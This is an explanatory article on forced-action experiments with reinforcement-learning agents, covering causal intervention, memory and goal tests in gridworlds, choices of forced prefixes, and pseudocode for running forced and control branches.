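# Forcing a reinforcement-learning agent's first actions to test how its later behaviour depends on them

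## What a forced-action experiment is

A forced-action experiment tests how a reinforcement-learning agent's later behaviour depends on its first actions. The agent is a computer program that learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts its choices to increase the total reward. Once training has finished, the experimenter overrides the agent's first few actions, lets it choose the rest, and compares its later behaviour with runs in which nobody interfered.

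Suppose an agent is trained on a grid of seven columns and five rows, where a solid block fills the middle and leaves a corridor one cell wide round the edge. The agent starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the exit is in the middle of the top row, ten moves away by either the left-hand or the right-hand route. Each move goes in the direction the agent chose with probability 0.9 and slips sideways with probability 0.1, with either side equally likely. A slip into a wall leaves the agent where it was. After training, this agent goes right. The experimenter forces it to go left for three steps, which usually takes it to the bottom left corner, and then lets it choose its own actions. It may continue up the left-hand side and reach the exit in seven more moves, or turn round and take the right-hand route it learned, which is thirteen moves from the corner. It may also do neither and get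 stuck against a wall, since it rarely reached that corner in training.

The three imposed moves are the *forced prefix*, and the step at which the agent regains control is the *handover point*. The corner is an *off-policy state*, one that the agent could reach but does not when it chooses its own actions.

### The basic terms, in the grid

The *state* of this environment is the cell the agent occupies. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. The policy may always give the same action in the same cell, or it may give each action a probability. An *episode* is one run from start to exit, and its *trajectory* is the sequence of states, observations, actions and rewards in that run.

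Suppose that every step costs a reward of −1 until the agent is out, a common choice for mazes according to the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The *return*, the sum of rewards from a given point to the end of the run, is then minus the number of steps still to come. Without slips the agent's return from the start would be −10; with them it averages about −11.2. Many tasks also discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return from step t becomes

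Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The grid does without this (γ = 1).

The grid is a *Markov decision process*, which means the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. How the agent reached a cell doesn't affect where its next move will take it. The state must therefore include anything from the past that affects these probabilities. If the floor grew more slippery with every slip, for example, the state would have to include the number of slips so far as well as the cell.

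So far the agent has received its exact cell as input. If it instead receives only whether each of the four neighbouring cells is open, its *observation* contains less information than the state, and the environment is *partially observable*. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought this setting into artificial intelligence from operations research. With this input, the corridors along the bottom and top look identical, with walls above and below and open cells on either side. On the right-hand route, the agent has to go right along the bottom and left along the top. A *memoryless policy* chooses each action from the current observation alone, so it treats the two corridors the same way.

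A recurrent neural network can solve the problem by carrying a set of numbers, called its *hidden state*, from each step to the next. In the notation of *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the hidden state at step t is hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the current observation, and the action depends on hₜ. The hidden state can therefore record that the agent has already turned two corners.

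### Through the world and through memory

Forcing an agent to take three steps to the left puts it in a different cell, where it receives a different observation. A memoryless policy depends only on the current observation, so in the bottom left corner the agent picks its next action with the same probabilities whether the experimenter steered it there or it walked there unprompted.

A recurrent agent also arrives with a hidden state shaped by the observations along the way and, in many designs, by its actions. The agent in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024), for example, receives its previous action, joined to the current observation, at every step. There is no single standard way to feed actions into the hidden-state update. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026) compared several in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks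 in Reinforcement Learning* and noted that published work often leaves out such details. An experimenter therefore has to check how a given agent was built before saying how a forced action could have affected its hidden state.

On the slippery floor, all three forced moves slip into the wall once in a thousand runs, so the agent is still in the start cell at the handover point and the environment is unchanged. A memoryless agent then goes right as usual, but a recurrent agent that receives its own actions as input has three moves to the left in its memory and may act differently.

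### Why forcing differs from selecting

Recorded runs in which the agent went left without being forced can't reliably replace forced runs, although searching for them would take less work. Often there are none, because the policy never goes left. Any that exist are a biased sample. Whatever made the agent go left in those runs, perhaps an unusual hidden state or something it observed, may still affect its behaviour after the third step, and might have produced the same later behaviour even if the agent had not gone left.

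*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind technical report, describes a gridworld in which a reward lies behind a door that is sometimes closed, and a key opens the door. One agent fetched the key almost every time the door was closed and about half the time when it was open. In the runs where the agent chose not to take the key, it still collected the reward with probability 0.989. When the researchers prevented the agent from picking up the key, the probability was 0.497. The agent rarely skipped the key when the door was closed, so nearly all the runs without a key had an open door, and someone who had only those records would have concluded that the key was useless.

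Causal inference has a notation for this distinction. P(Y = y | X = x) is the probability of y among the cases in which X happened to be x. P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability of y when somebody sets X to x. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define the second through a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable's value from its causes and from random background factors. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *ReCCoVER* (2022) describes the operation on a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, where it removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of X. In the grid, the experimenter overrides the policy for the first three actions, but those actions still move the agent and enter its memory.

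Observing an action and forcing it can even lead to opposite conclusions about its effect. In an invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, patients who take a drug survive with probability 0.74, and those who don't survive with probability 0.32. Yet the survival probability would be 0.25 if everyone had to take the drug and 0.40 if nobody took it. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with a symptom that only naturally resistant people develop, and most of those people would have survived anyway.

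Runs in which the agent chose left once are as good as runs in which the experimenter forced that move if the agent receives its exact cell, has no memory, and chooses left in the start cell at random. The same may not hold for three moves in a row. If the agent is more likely to keep choosing left once it has moved from the start cell, runs in which it chose left three times will contain fewer slips than runs in which the experimenter forced all three moves.

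The textbook vocabulary of reinforcement learning already includes a forced-action experiment one step long. The *action value* q(s, a) in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is the expected return from starting in state s, taking action a whatever the policy would have chosen, and following the policy from then on. A longer forced prefix extends the same idea:

E[G₀ | do(a₀ = left, a₁ = left, a₂ = left), then follow the policy]

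Forcing can also reveal which of two things drives the other. Déletang and colleagues put a red and a blue agent in a corridor, where both step left or right at the same time. One agent leads by choosing at random, and the other copies it, except that it acts at random 10 percent of the time. Observation alone left the probability that blue was the leader at 0.5, no matter how long they watched. The researchers then forced red to go left. The probability that blue was leading rose to 0.823 when blue went right and fell to 0.361 when blue also went left.

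### Three kinds of causal question

An *association* question is about which things occur together, such as how long the agent took to get out in the runs where it went left. An *intervention* question is about what will happen if somebody acts, such as how long the agent will take if the experimenter makes it go left. A *counterfactual* question is about how a finished run would have gone if something in it had been different. For example, if the agent went right and needed twelve steps, how many would it have needed in that same run had it gone left?

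*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) ties association to watching another agent act and intervention to acting oneself. Evidence from one of the three levels does not in general answer questions at a higher level. Records of an agent acting freely do not establish what would happen if its actions were forced. According to *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, controlled experiments also cannot establish what would have happened to a particular patient without the drug, since nobody can run the same patient again. A simulated agent can be a partial exception because it can be run again, although chance events make the question harder.

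### The loop with its random seed written out

Running an agent again requires control over chance. Déletang and colleagues start from the probabilities that govern each step of the exchange between agent and environment, and then move all the randomness into one quantity, the seed ω:

- wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω): the world state follows from the previous world state and action
- oₜ = O(wₜ, ω): the observation follows from the world state
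- mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω): the agent's memory follows from its previous memory and the observation
- aₜ = A(mₜ, ω): the action follows from the memory

Once ω is fixed, every line is a deterministic function, as in a program that draws pseudo-random numbers from a seed. Here M does not take the previous action as an input, so a forced action can affect memory only through the next observation. For an agent that reads its own actions, the third line also needs aₜ₋₁ as an input.

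In the grid, ω can be a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each step, where any number below 0.1 means a slip. Suppose the list begins 0.62, 0.03, 0.48. Without forcing, the agent moves right, slips into the wall, and moves right again, ending two cells right of the start. The experimenter then restarts with the same list and forces three moves left. The second move slips again, so the agent ends two cells left of the start, one short of the corner. Over many seeds, three forced moves left reach the corner with probability 0.9³, or 0.729.

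Rewinding works because the simulator can recompute any part of a run exactly from its seed. Déletang and colleagues store each step as the seed, the states of the world and memory, and the observation and action. A new seed at the first step gives an entirely new trajectory, while a change at a later step keeps everything before it and starts a *branch*, a run that shares its past with the original. The *control branch* starts from the same saved point but lets the agent take its own actions. For a recurrent agent, the saved point has to include the memory as well as the world, or the agent will start the new branch with a hidden state left over from the old one.

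### Forcing actions and other interventions

An experimenter can take hold of the loop at any of its four lines, and only one of these interventions is a forced action.

| What the experimenter sets | In the grid | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|
| The action, aₜ | Make the agent move left three times | World and memory both change, through steps that the environment allows |
| The world state, wₜ | Put the agent straight into the corner | The agent is in the corner with no journey in its memory |
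| The observation, oₜ | Show it the corner's surroundings while it stands at the start | The world stays the same, and the agent's input no longer matches it |
| The memory, mₜ, or other activations | Copy in the hidden state from a run that went left | The agent stands at the start with the memory of another run |

Researchers do not always distinguish forcing an agent's actions from setting the world state directly, and the difference affects what a result means. The memory test in the DeepMind report, for instance, pushes an agent across a corridor partway through a run, which sets the world state and not the action. If an agent behaves differently when placed in a corner than when forced to walk there, it is using something it retained from the walk. A forced walk has the advantage that every step obeys the rules of the environment, whereas placement can create a situation that no sequence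 of moves could reach. However, a forced walk can still combine a place and a memory that never occurred together in training, and the agent's response to that combination may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

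## Turning a question about the agent into a prediction

A forced-action run can distinguish two explanations of an agent's behaviour only if they imply different probabilities for what the agent does after the handover point. The experimenter should write those probabilities down before the first run, because an explanation invented afterwards can fit almost any behaviour. For instance, an agent that turns round in the bottom left corner of the grid could be following a habit, using a memory of where it came from, or avoiding a corridor it rarely visited in training.

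### The mimic experiment by hand

Déletang and colleagues ran a corridor experiment in which they forced the red agent to go left, and the probabilities can be checked by hand. At the start, each agent is equally likely to be the leader. If blue leads, forcing red has no effect on blue, which goes left with probability 0.5. If red leads, blue copies the forced move with a 10 percent mismatch rate, so it goes left with probability 0.9.

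Bayes' rule weights each account by the probability it gave to what actually happened:

P(blue leads | do(red left), blue left) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.357

P(blue leads | do(red left), blue right) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.833

The published values are 0.361 and 0.823. The small difference is probably because Déletang and colleagues estimated the copying probabilities from 1,000 simulated runs. Their description leaves the mismatch rate somewhat uncertain. If the copying agent's random actions are an even choice between two directions, half of them would still match the leader. The mismatch rate would then be 5 percent and the results would be 0.345 and 0.909, which fit the published values less well.

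Without forcing, the two accounts assign the same probability to every combination, such as 0.45 (0.5 × 0.9) for both agents going left. That is why only watching left the probability at 0.5.

A mismatch is fairly strong evidence that blue leads, since it is five times as likely if blue leads as if red leads. A single match is weaker evidence that red leads, because it is only 1.8 times as likely if red leads as if blue leads. But if the roles stay fixed and blue matches five forced moves in a row, the probability that blue leads falls to 0.05.

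### Five pairs of accounts

The way the agent reached a cell may affect what it does there if it has a memory, but should not if it is memoryless.

Forcing the first moves can test whether the agent plays a fixed action sequence or responds to feedback. The route it learned in the grid is three moves right, four up and three left. After three forced moves left, an agent that plays this list by a step counter would continue with the fourth entry. Slips aside, it would climb the left-hand side and then push left against the wall three times. If the list starts only at the handover point, the agent would walk back to the start, push up against the block four times and return to the corner. An agent that responds to what it observes should find the exit. Ordinary runs on the slippery floor already give a good deal of evidence, because a fixed list gets the agent out in ten steps only if nothing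 slips, which has probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

An agent that pursues the exit efficiently should take the shorter route from wherever it stands. After a single forced move left, the exit is nine moves away by the left-hand route and eleven by the right-hand one, so this agent should continue left. An agent with a habit of taking the right-hand route would go back through the start cell and follow that route instead. The two predictions therefore differ after just one forced move. Both agents reach the exit, so the experimenter has to record the route as well as the arrival.

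A planning agent works out the consequences of several possible actions before it picks one, while a reflex agent goes straight from its current input and memory to an action. Forcing moves in the grid cannot distinguish the two, because the grid has only twenty open cells and a reflex agent that had memorised the best action for each cell would get out efficiently after any forced prefix. The predictions differ when the agent faces a layout it has not met before, or when the experimenter holds it still for a few thinking steps, during which the network keeps computing. The extra steps may help a planner choose better but should not help a reflex agent.

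A committed agent sticks to the destination it first chose, even when another has become just as good or better. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared human players with a simulated decision-maker that chose afresh at each step, favouring the best action for its current position and ignoring earlier moves. Players steered a figure across a 15 × 15 map to either of two equally distant restaurants. They were told to use as few steps as possible and warned that any move might drift off course. In the last trial, as soon as a player moved towards one restaurant and away from the other, the game deliberately moved the figure one cell in the opposite direction, leaving it closer to the restaurant the player had not chosen. Of 50 players, 35 still went to their first choice, while the simulated decision-maker did so in none of 50 runs.

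In earlier trials, some of the random drifts left the figure equally far from both restaurants. Players then stuck with their first choice in 30 of 41 cases, and the simulated decision-maker did so in 26 of 52. Equal distances are an especially clear test because an agent that chooses afresh should pick each side half the time, unless it has some other bias.

In this design, the players had already revealed a choice when the game overrode them. If an experimenter adapts it to a trained agent and forces the agent from its first step, the agent has made no choice of its own to stick to. The experimenter should let the agent act freely until it reveals a direction before taking over.

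*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) proposes a numerical measure of commitment, the "intention quotient", which compares a policy with the best and worst possible policies for reaching a given event. The measure does not model when an agent reconsiders, so an agent that decides afresh at every step but happens to make the same choice each time could score as high as a committed one.

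The table lists the predictions for the grid. The last row assumes an agent that goes left in half of its ordinary runs and right in the other half.

| Question | What the experimenter does | Prediction of one account | Prediction of its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory or none? | Force right-left-left in some runs and left-right-left in others, which lead to the same cell | Memory: later behaviour may differ between the two prefixes | No memory: later behaviour has the same distribution after both |
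| Fixed sequence or feedback? | Force three moves left | Fixed sequence: the agent plays its usual list and ends up against a wall | Feedback: the agent's moves suit its new position |
| Goal or route? | Force one, two or three moves left | Goal: the agent continues by the left-hand route, now the shorter one | Route: the agent turns back and takes the right-hand route |
| Planning or reflex? | Hold the agent still before a choice in an unfamiliar layout | Planning: choices may improve with extra steps | Reflex: extra steps bring no improvement |
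| Commitment or fresh choice? | Let the agent take one step, then force it back to the start cell | Commitment: the agent usually repeats its first direction | Fresh choice: the agent goes each way half the time |

These accounts overlap. Commitment needs some record of the first choice, so an agent that commits must have either memory or something in the world that preserves the choice. Planning and reflex are both compatible with memory. An agent may also turn back from the left-hand side for reasons other than habit. For example, training may have given it a poor estimate of how long that side takes.

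### The same-state test

The prediction for a memoryless agent follows from a short derivation. Let k be the handover step, s the state at that step, and π(a | s) the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. Let p(s′, r | s, a) be the probability that the environment then moves to state s′ and gives reward r. Suppose that the agent observes the full state. The probability of any particular continuation is then a product:

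P(continuation | Sₖ = s, do(prefix)) = π(aₖ | s) · p(sₖ₊₁, rₖ₊₁ | s, aₖ) · π(aₖ₊₁ | sₖ₊₁) · p(sₖ₊₂, rₖ₊₂ | sₖ₊₁, aₖ₊₁) · …

The prefix does not appear on the right-hand side. It is absent from the policy's factors because the policy has no memory, and from the environment's factors because of the Markov assumption, which defines a Markov decision process. Two prefixes that end in the same state must therefore give the same distribution of continuations, and of anything calculated from a continuation, such as the route or the return from the handover point. The return from the start of the episode can still differ, because it includes the rewards collected during the prefix.

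In the grid, right-left-left and left-right-left each take the agent one cell to the left of the start with probability 0.747. This is the sum of 0.729 for runs without a slip and 0.018 for runs in which two slips cancel out. The experimenter keeps the runs that end in that cell and compares what the agent does afterwards. Individual runs will still differ because of later slips and any randomness in the policy, so the comparison needs many runs.

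For a recurrent agent, π(a | s) becomes π(a | s, m), where m is the hidden state. The prefix can change m and so affect every later action. A difference between the two sets of continuations counts against the memoryless account. A match is weaker evidence for it, since the agent may have memory that it does not use in this task, or the two prefixes may have left the same relevant information in memory. It helps to choose prefixes that differ in information the agent might retain.

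### What else could break the equality

A difference in later behaviour shows that at least one of the derivation's assumptions is false, but not necessarily the assumption that the agent has no memory.

Later behaviour may also differ because of some part of the environment's state that the experimenter overlooked. If a floor grows more slippery with every slip, two runs that reach the same cell after different numbers of slips are in different states, and even a memoryless agent will on average take longer to get out from one than from the other. The network's action probabilities can help find the cause. If the inputs at the handover point are identical but the probabilities differ, the agent has kept information from earlier steps. If the probabilities match whenever the inputs match, and the outcomes still differ, the environment is the more likely source.

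Time can also be part of the state. If an episode ends after a fixed number of steps, or the agent can observe a step counter, a prefix of three moves and a prefix of five lead to different states even if they end in the same cell. Using prefixes of equal length avoids this problem.

Many agents receive their last few observations together, as stacked frames. Even if such an agent has no hidden state, its current input still contains part of the forced prefix. The experimenter can control for this by giving both prefixes the same ending. With four stacked frames, the experimenter could force right-left or left-right, both of which return the agent to the start, and then force three more moves left. In runs without slips, the last four observations are then identical. If the difference in behaviour disappears, the stacked frames explain it. If it remains, either the agent has some longer memory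 or the state of the environment still depends on the earlier moves.

*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) presents a statistical test for how much history a state has to include. The test predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the previous state and action from the current ones. If the Markov assumption holds, the errors of the two predictions should be unrelated. An experimenter can apply the test to the current observation alone, then to the last two observations with the action between them, and so on until it no longer detects a violation. If it still detects one with many steps included, the environment probably has variables that the observations do not reveal. The test assumes that the actions depended only on the current state, so data from random actions would suit it better than data from a recurrent agent whose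 memory is in question.

### The floor-memory experiment

Déletang and colleagues tested memory in a T-shaped maze with a wide corridor. A tile at the start of the corridor shows where the reward is, with grass for the left arm and sand for the right. The agent can see only one tile around itself, so it can no longer see the cue when it has to turn. They tested two agents, one with a recurrent memory layer and one without.

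Both agents did well when they chose all their own actions. The agent with memory reached the correct end with an estimated probability of 0.996 for either cue, and the agent without memory with 0.990 for grass and 0.977 for sand. Both also moved early to the side of the corridor that matched the cue. The memoryless agent could therefore solve the task by choosing a side while the cue was in view and then following the nearest wall, because its position in the corridor recorded which cue it had seen.

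After three steps, the researchers pushed the agent across to the opposite wall and let it continue. The push serves the same purpose as a few forced sideways moves, though it is not itself a forced action. An agent that relies on its position should then go to the wrong end, while one that remembers the cue should cross back. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations with the push and 1,000 without.

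| Probability of reaching the correct end | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Grass cue, no push | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand cue, no push | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass cue, pushed to the right | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Sand cue, pushed to the left | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The push had no visible effect on the agent with memory and almost always misled the other. The value 0.996 recurs partly because the estimation method in effect adds one imaginary run to each outcome, so 250 successes in 250 runs would give 251/252, or 0.996. Déletang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the difference between the agents is far too large to be due to chance.

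With a sand cue and no push, the memoryless agent went along the right-hand side in nearly all runs and ended on the left in 2.3 percent. After a grass cue and a push to the right, it ended on the left in 10.7 percent. Under the same-state test, these two figures should agree apart from sampling error if the push exactly reproduced the state of an ordinary sand run. Memory cannot explain the gap, because this agent has none. The push may have put the agent in a cell that it seldom occupied in ordinary runs. The reward was also on the other side, and an agent that can see one tile ahead might see that the end was empty and turn round before reaching it. Neither explanation accounts for the lack of a similar gap on the left, where the figures were 0.4 percent with a push and 1.0 percent without.

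### Information stored in the environment

The world can hold information for an agent in ways other than position. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. Its example is the folded corner of a page, which shows a reader that the page was once unfolded. The paper proves that at least one observation can be removed from a history containing an artifact without losing any information about the next observation.

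In their experiments, agents learned to find a goal in a 13 × 13 grid, with or without a visible path. An agent that could see the shortest path and had 16 adjustable weights per action collected more reward than an agent with 64 weights per action and no path. Martin and colleagues take this as evidence that the environment replaced part of the agent's memory. But a ready-made shortest path also shows the way to the goal, so it would help even an agent that had no past to record. Another of their experiments is closer to the idea of external memory because the path forms as the agent moves.

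In a forced-action experiment, a trail of this kind is part of the environment's state. Two prefixes that end in the same cell but leave different trails therefore end in different states, and even a memoryless agent may respond differently to each. The experimenter can erase the trail when the agent starts choosing its own actions, or make it the same in both branches. Any difference in behaviour that this removes was caused by the trail, while any that remains needs another explanation, such as the agent's hidden state.

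### Comparing whole continuations

The same-state test also works on systems that have to work out their position from their own past moves. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to give turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan. The input was an origin, a destination and the directions so far. The state is the current intersection and the destination, so two sequences of directions that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow exactly the same continuations.

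Almost all of the models' predicted turns were legal. Yet a model trained on shortest paths allowed the same continuations in only about 10 percent of the comparisons, and a model trained on random walks did so in about 50 percent. These networks need the earlier directions to track position, but their failure shows that depending on history can also be a defect. The agent in the T-maze used its history to recover the cue, whereas the direction models treated some histories differently when the difference should not have mattered.

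The results also suggest comparing the whole continuation after the handover point, not just the first action, because two branches can agree for many steps before they differ. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a model that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. It can make an illegal move only once a column is full.

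Vafa and colleagues then forced detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's chosen direction with another legal one that kept the destination within reach.

| Training data | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The collapse in the first row probably happens because the model trained on shortest paths loses track of its position after an unusual turn. A fixed action sequence could also produce this collapse, but these models respond to the directions in their input, including the forced ones. Failure after a forced prefix is therefore weak evidence for a fixed sequence unless the agent's moves match those it would have made without the prefix. The experimenter should write out those moves in advance.

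### Why returning to a target does not prove a single goal

Success after displacement can also be misread. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a memoryless network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the top right five-by-five region. When Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the policy went to the cheese in some mazes, went to the top right corner in others, and reached neither in a few.

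The researchers collected 5,239 runs from mazes with a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide. The policy reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of the runs, so always predicting cheese would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4 percent of the time using three features of the maze: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two squares. The policy's target therefore depended in part on the layout. Straight-line distance seemed to matter even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, although only steps would matter to an agent that sought the cheese efficiently.

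This analysis is correlational, but interventions inside the network support it. Mini and colleagues identified eleven channels, sets of internal values laid out like a map, that seemed to track the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the values in those channels with values from another maze. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place.

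Suppose an experimenter forces this policy into a dead end, hands back control, and sees it come out and go to the cheese. This is strong evidence against a fixed action sequence, but it does not show that the policy would pursue cheese in the next maze. Even success in three different mazes would be unsurprising, since a policy that reaches the cheese 71.4 percent of the time would succeed in all three more than a third of the time. The route is not evidence of a preference between routes either, because these mazes have no loops and there is only one direct way from the dead end to the cheese.

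The forced prefix may even change which target the agent heads for. If it carries the agent past the original decision square, the paths to the cheese and the corner may divide at a different place, with different distances to the cheese. If the agent has a single goal, it should head for the cheese wherever the cheese and the handover point are. If it has several goals, its target should change with the layout. The features that Mini and colleagues found suggest that it should then go to the corner more often when the cheese is far from the corner and many steps from the decision square. To test this, the experimenter has to vary the position of the cheese and the handover point separately, and record whether the agent reaches the cheese, the corner or neither.

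## Choosing the forced actions and running the branches

The forced actions determine where the agent is and what its memory contains when it regains control. Experimenters can take these actions from six main sources.

| Forced actions | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Uses up time without steering the agent | Other things in the environment may keep moving |
| Random actions | Need no theory of the agent and lead to varied states | Often leave the agent close to where it began |
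| The agent's second choice | Stays close to the agent's usual behaviour | May have no real effect |
| The opposite of its choice | Gives a strong contrast | Many actions have no opposite |
| A human's opening | Leads to states that arise in purposeful play | Takes time to collect, and people may have other aims |
| Another agent's opening | Gives similar variety without volunteers | The two agents may play in much the same way |

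### Six kinds of prefix

Forcing the agent to do nothing is mainly useful as a comparison. An agent forced to walk for ten steps loses time as well as changing place, while an agent forced to wait for ten steps loses the same amount of time without walking. But the environment can change while the agent waits. In Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points by travelling along the lines of a board, five enemies move on a fixed timetable, so they keep moving while the player waits. Some environments have no waiting action. In the grid, the nearest substitute is to push up against the block, but each push has a one in ten chance of moving the agent a cell to the left or right.

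Random actions waste many runs. If all four directions in the grid are equally likely, then after three random moves the agent is in the start cell 31 percent of the time and in one of the bottom corners only 3 percent. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used longer random prefixes on agents trained to play Amidar. Each agent followed its own policy for 100 to 900 steps, took 10 or 20 random actions, and then resumed its policy. The researchers warn that the resulting states may overlap with states the agent reaches anyway.

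The agent's second choice is the action with the second-highest probability, or the second-highest estimated value if the network ranks actions by value. In the start cell of the grid, this could be a push against the block, which usually leaves the agent where it was. The experimenter can avoid this by forcing the highest-ranked alternative that moves the agent. If the agent strongly favours its first choice, the ranking of the other actions may mean little, because training does little to order them.

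Forcing the opposite of the agent's choice works for movement, where left is the opposite of right, but actions such as picking up a key or sending a message have no obvious opposite.

A human's opening can take the agent far into a game. Witty and colleagues had four people play 30 games each, selected 75 action sequences of more than 1,000 steps, and took nine states from each sequence. They note that people may play for novelty or entertainment rather than a high score. They also took openings from five agents that differed in network size or training, and tested each agent from states that the other four had reached. Agents' openings are easy to produce in large numbers, but agents that learned the same game by similar methods may choose similar actions. The experimenter can check for this by recording how often the tested agent would have chosen the same action.

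Amidar is deterministic, so replaying a human's actions always leads to the state the human reached. In a random environment, the replay may lead to a different state, so the experimenter has to restore a saved state from the human's game instead. A recurrent agent also needs the observations from that game as input, or its hidden state will contain nothing about how the game reached that point.

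### Length, reversibility and plausibility

A single forced action is the easiest to interpret because it changes the least. A longer prefix can take the agent further from its usual states, but it also leaves more time for chance events, and the episode may end before the handover point. In Amidar, for example, an episode ends when the player touches an enemy. If the experimenter drops the runs that end early, the remaining runs are a biased sample because they include only those in which the player survived. It is better to report how many runs ended early and include their returns in the average. If many runs end early, a shorter prefix will probably give a clearer result.

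Forced actions can also do damage that the agent cannot undo. Witty and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld in which every action moves the agent one column to the right, so it can never go back. If the agent doesn't return to its usual route there, that is not evidence that it has abandoned the route. The grid with the slippery floor is easier to interpret because the agent can reverse every move, although doing so takes some time.

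A low return after the handover point may mean that the agent handles the situation badly or that no agent could do well from there. In the grid, the experimenter can tell which by calculating the best possible return from every cell. Witty and colleagues faced the same problem when they altered the Amidar board, so they trained a new agent on each kind of alteration to find out what score was attainable. The new agents scored between 14 and 94 percent of what the original agent scored on the normal board. The lowest score came from the version with some enemies removed, which should have been easier, so it probably reflects a failure of training. A specially trained agent's score is therefore only a lower bound on the best possible score.

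Forced actions may lead to a state that hardly any sensible policy would reach, or to one that is more familiar to the agent than it looks. Two of the Amidar agents had begun every training episode with 30 or 50 random actions, so a short random prefix at the start of a game would not be new to them. Experimenters should therefore find out how the agent explored during training. If they have access to the network, they can also measure how far a state is from the training states, as Witty and colleagues did for their altered boards by comparing the values in the network's last layer.

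Unusual opening actions can put an agent at a disadvantage even when they are designed to help. In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026) describe a system that runs several branches from a saved state and continues from the most promising one. They tried five ways to make the branches more varied, including openings written by a language model. All five gave lower average returns than openings sampled from the agent's own policy. Each method had only three random seeds, so no single comparison is conclusive, but all five would point the same way by chance only about 3 percent of the time. One explanation they offer is that unusual openings left the agent in states from which it played poorly.

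### A fixed list or a rule

The experimenter can force a fixed list of actions, such as left three times, or use a rule that picks each action from the current state, such as going left until the agent reaches the corner. On the slippery floor, the list always leads to a handover after three steps, with the agent in the corner in 72.9 percent of runs. With the rule, the handover always happens in the corner, but it comes after three steps in 72.9 percent of runs, four in 21.9 percent, and five or more in the remaining 5.2 percent. A rule is usually better for studying how the agent behaves in a particular state, unless the number of steps already taken affects what happens next.

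A rule based on the agent's own choices can take two agents to different states. Suppose the experimenter forces the opposite of whatever the agent chooses, for three steps with no slips. An agent with a habit of going right chooses right every time, so the rule moves it left three times, into the corner. An agent that takes the shortest route may also choose right at first, since both routes are equally long. After one forced move left, the left-hand route is shorter, so the agent chooses left and the rule sends it back to the start. The third step leaves it one cell left of the start. Any difference in what the two agents do next could then come from their positions rather than their policies. A fixed list of actions, or a rule that depends only on the environment, avoids this problem.

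### The procedure

The same loop can run both the forced and control branches, with the override switched off in the control branch. In the pseudocode below, k is the number of forced steps, and "memory" is the agent's hidden state.

```
let the agent play to the chosen starting point
snapshot = save(environment, observation, memory,
                previous action, random generators)

for each repetition i:
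    for each branch in (control, forced):
        restore(snapshot)
        set all random generators to seed i
        t = 0
        until the episode ends or the step limit is reached:
            choice, memory = network(observation,
                                     previous action, memory)
            if branch is forced and t < k:
                action = prefix[t]
            else:
                action = choice
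            observation, reward = environment.step(action)
            previous action = action
            record t, choice, action, observation, reward
            t = t + 1
```

During the forced steps, the network still receives every observation and selects an action, which the loop records but does not execute. Comparing these recorded actions with the forced ones shows where the agent would have acted differently. If they all match, the prefix has not changed the agent's behaviour, so the run cannot show how later behaviour depends on the first actions.

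Each repetition needs a new seed. If the experimenter restored the saved random generators each time, every repetition would produce the same run. Within a repetition, both branches use the same seed, which usually makes the difference between them less noisy.

### Details that change the result

The pseudocode updates the hidden state throughout the prefix, so the agent arrives in the corner with a record of the walk. Freezing the hidden state would instead leave the agent in the corner with the memory it had at the start cell, and resetting it would leave the agent with no memory. Both alternatives intervene on memory as well as on actions, but they can be useful as extra branches. If the agent turns back from the corner when its hidden state is up to date but continues up the left-hand side after a reset, something in its memory probably made it turn back.

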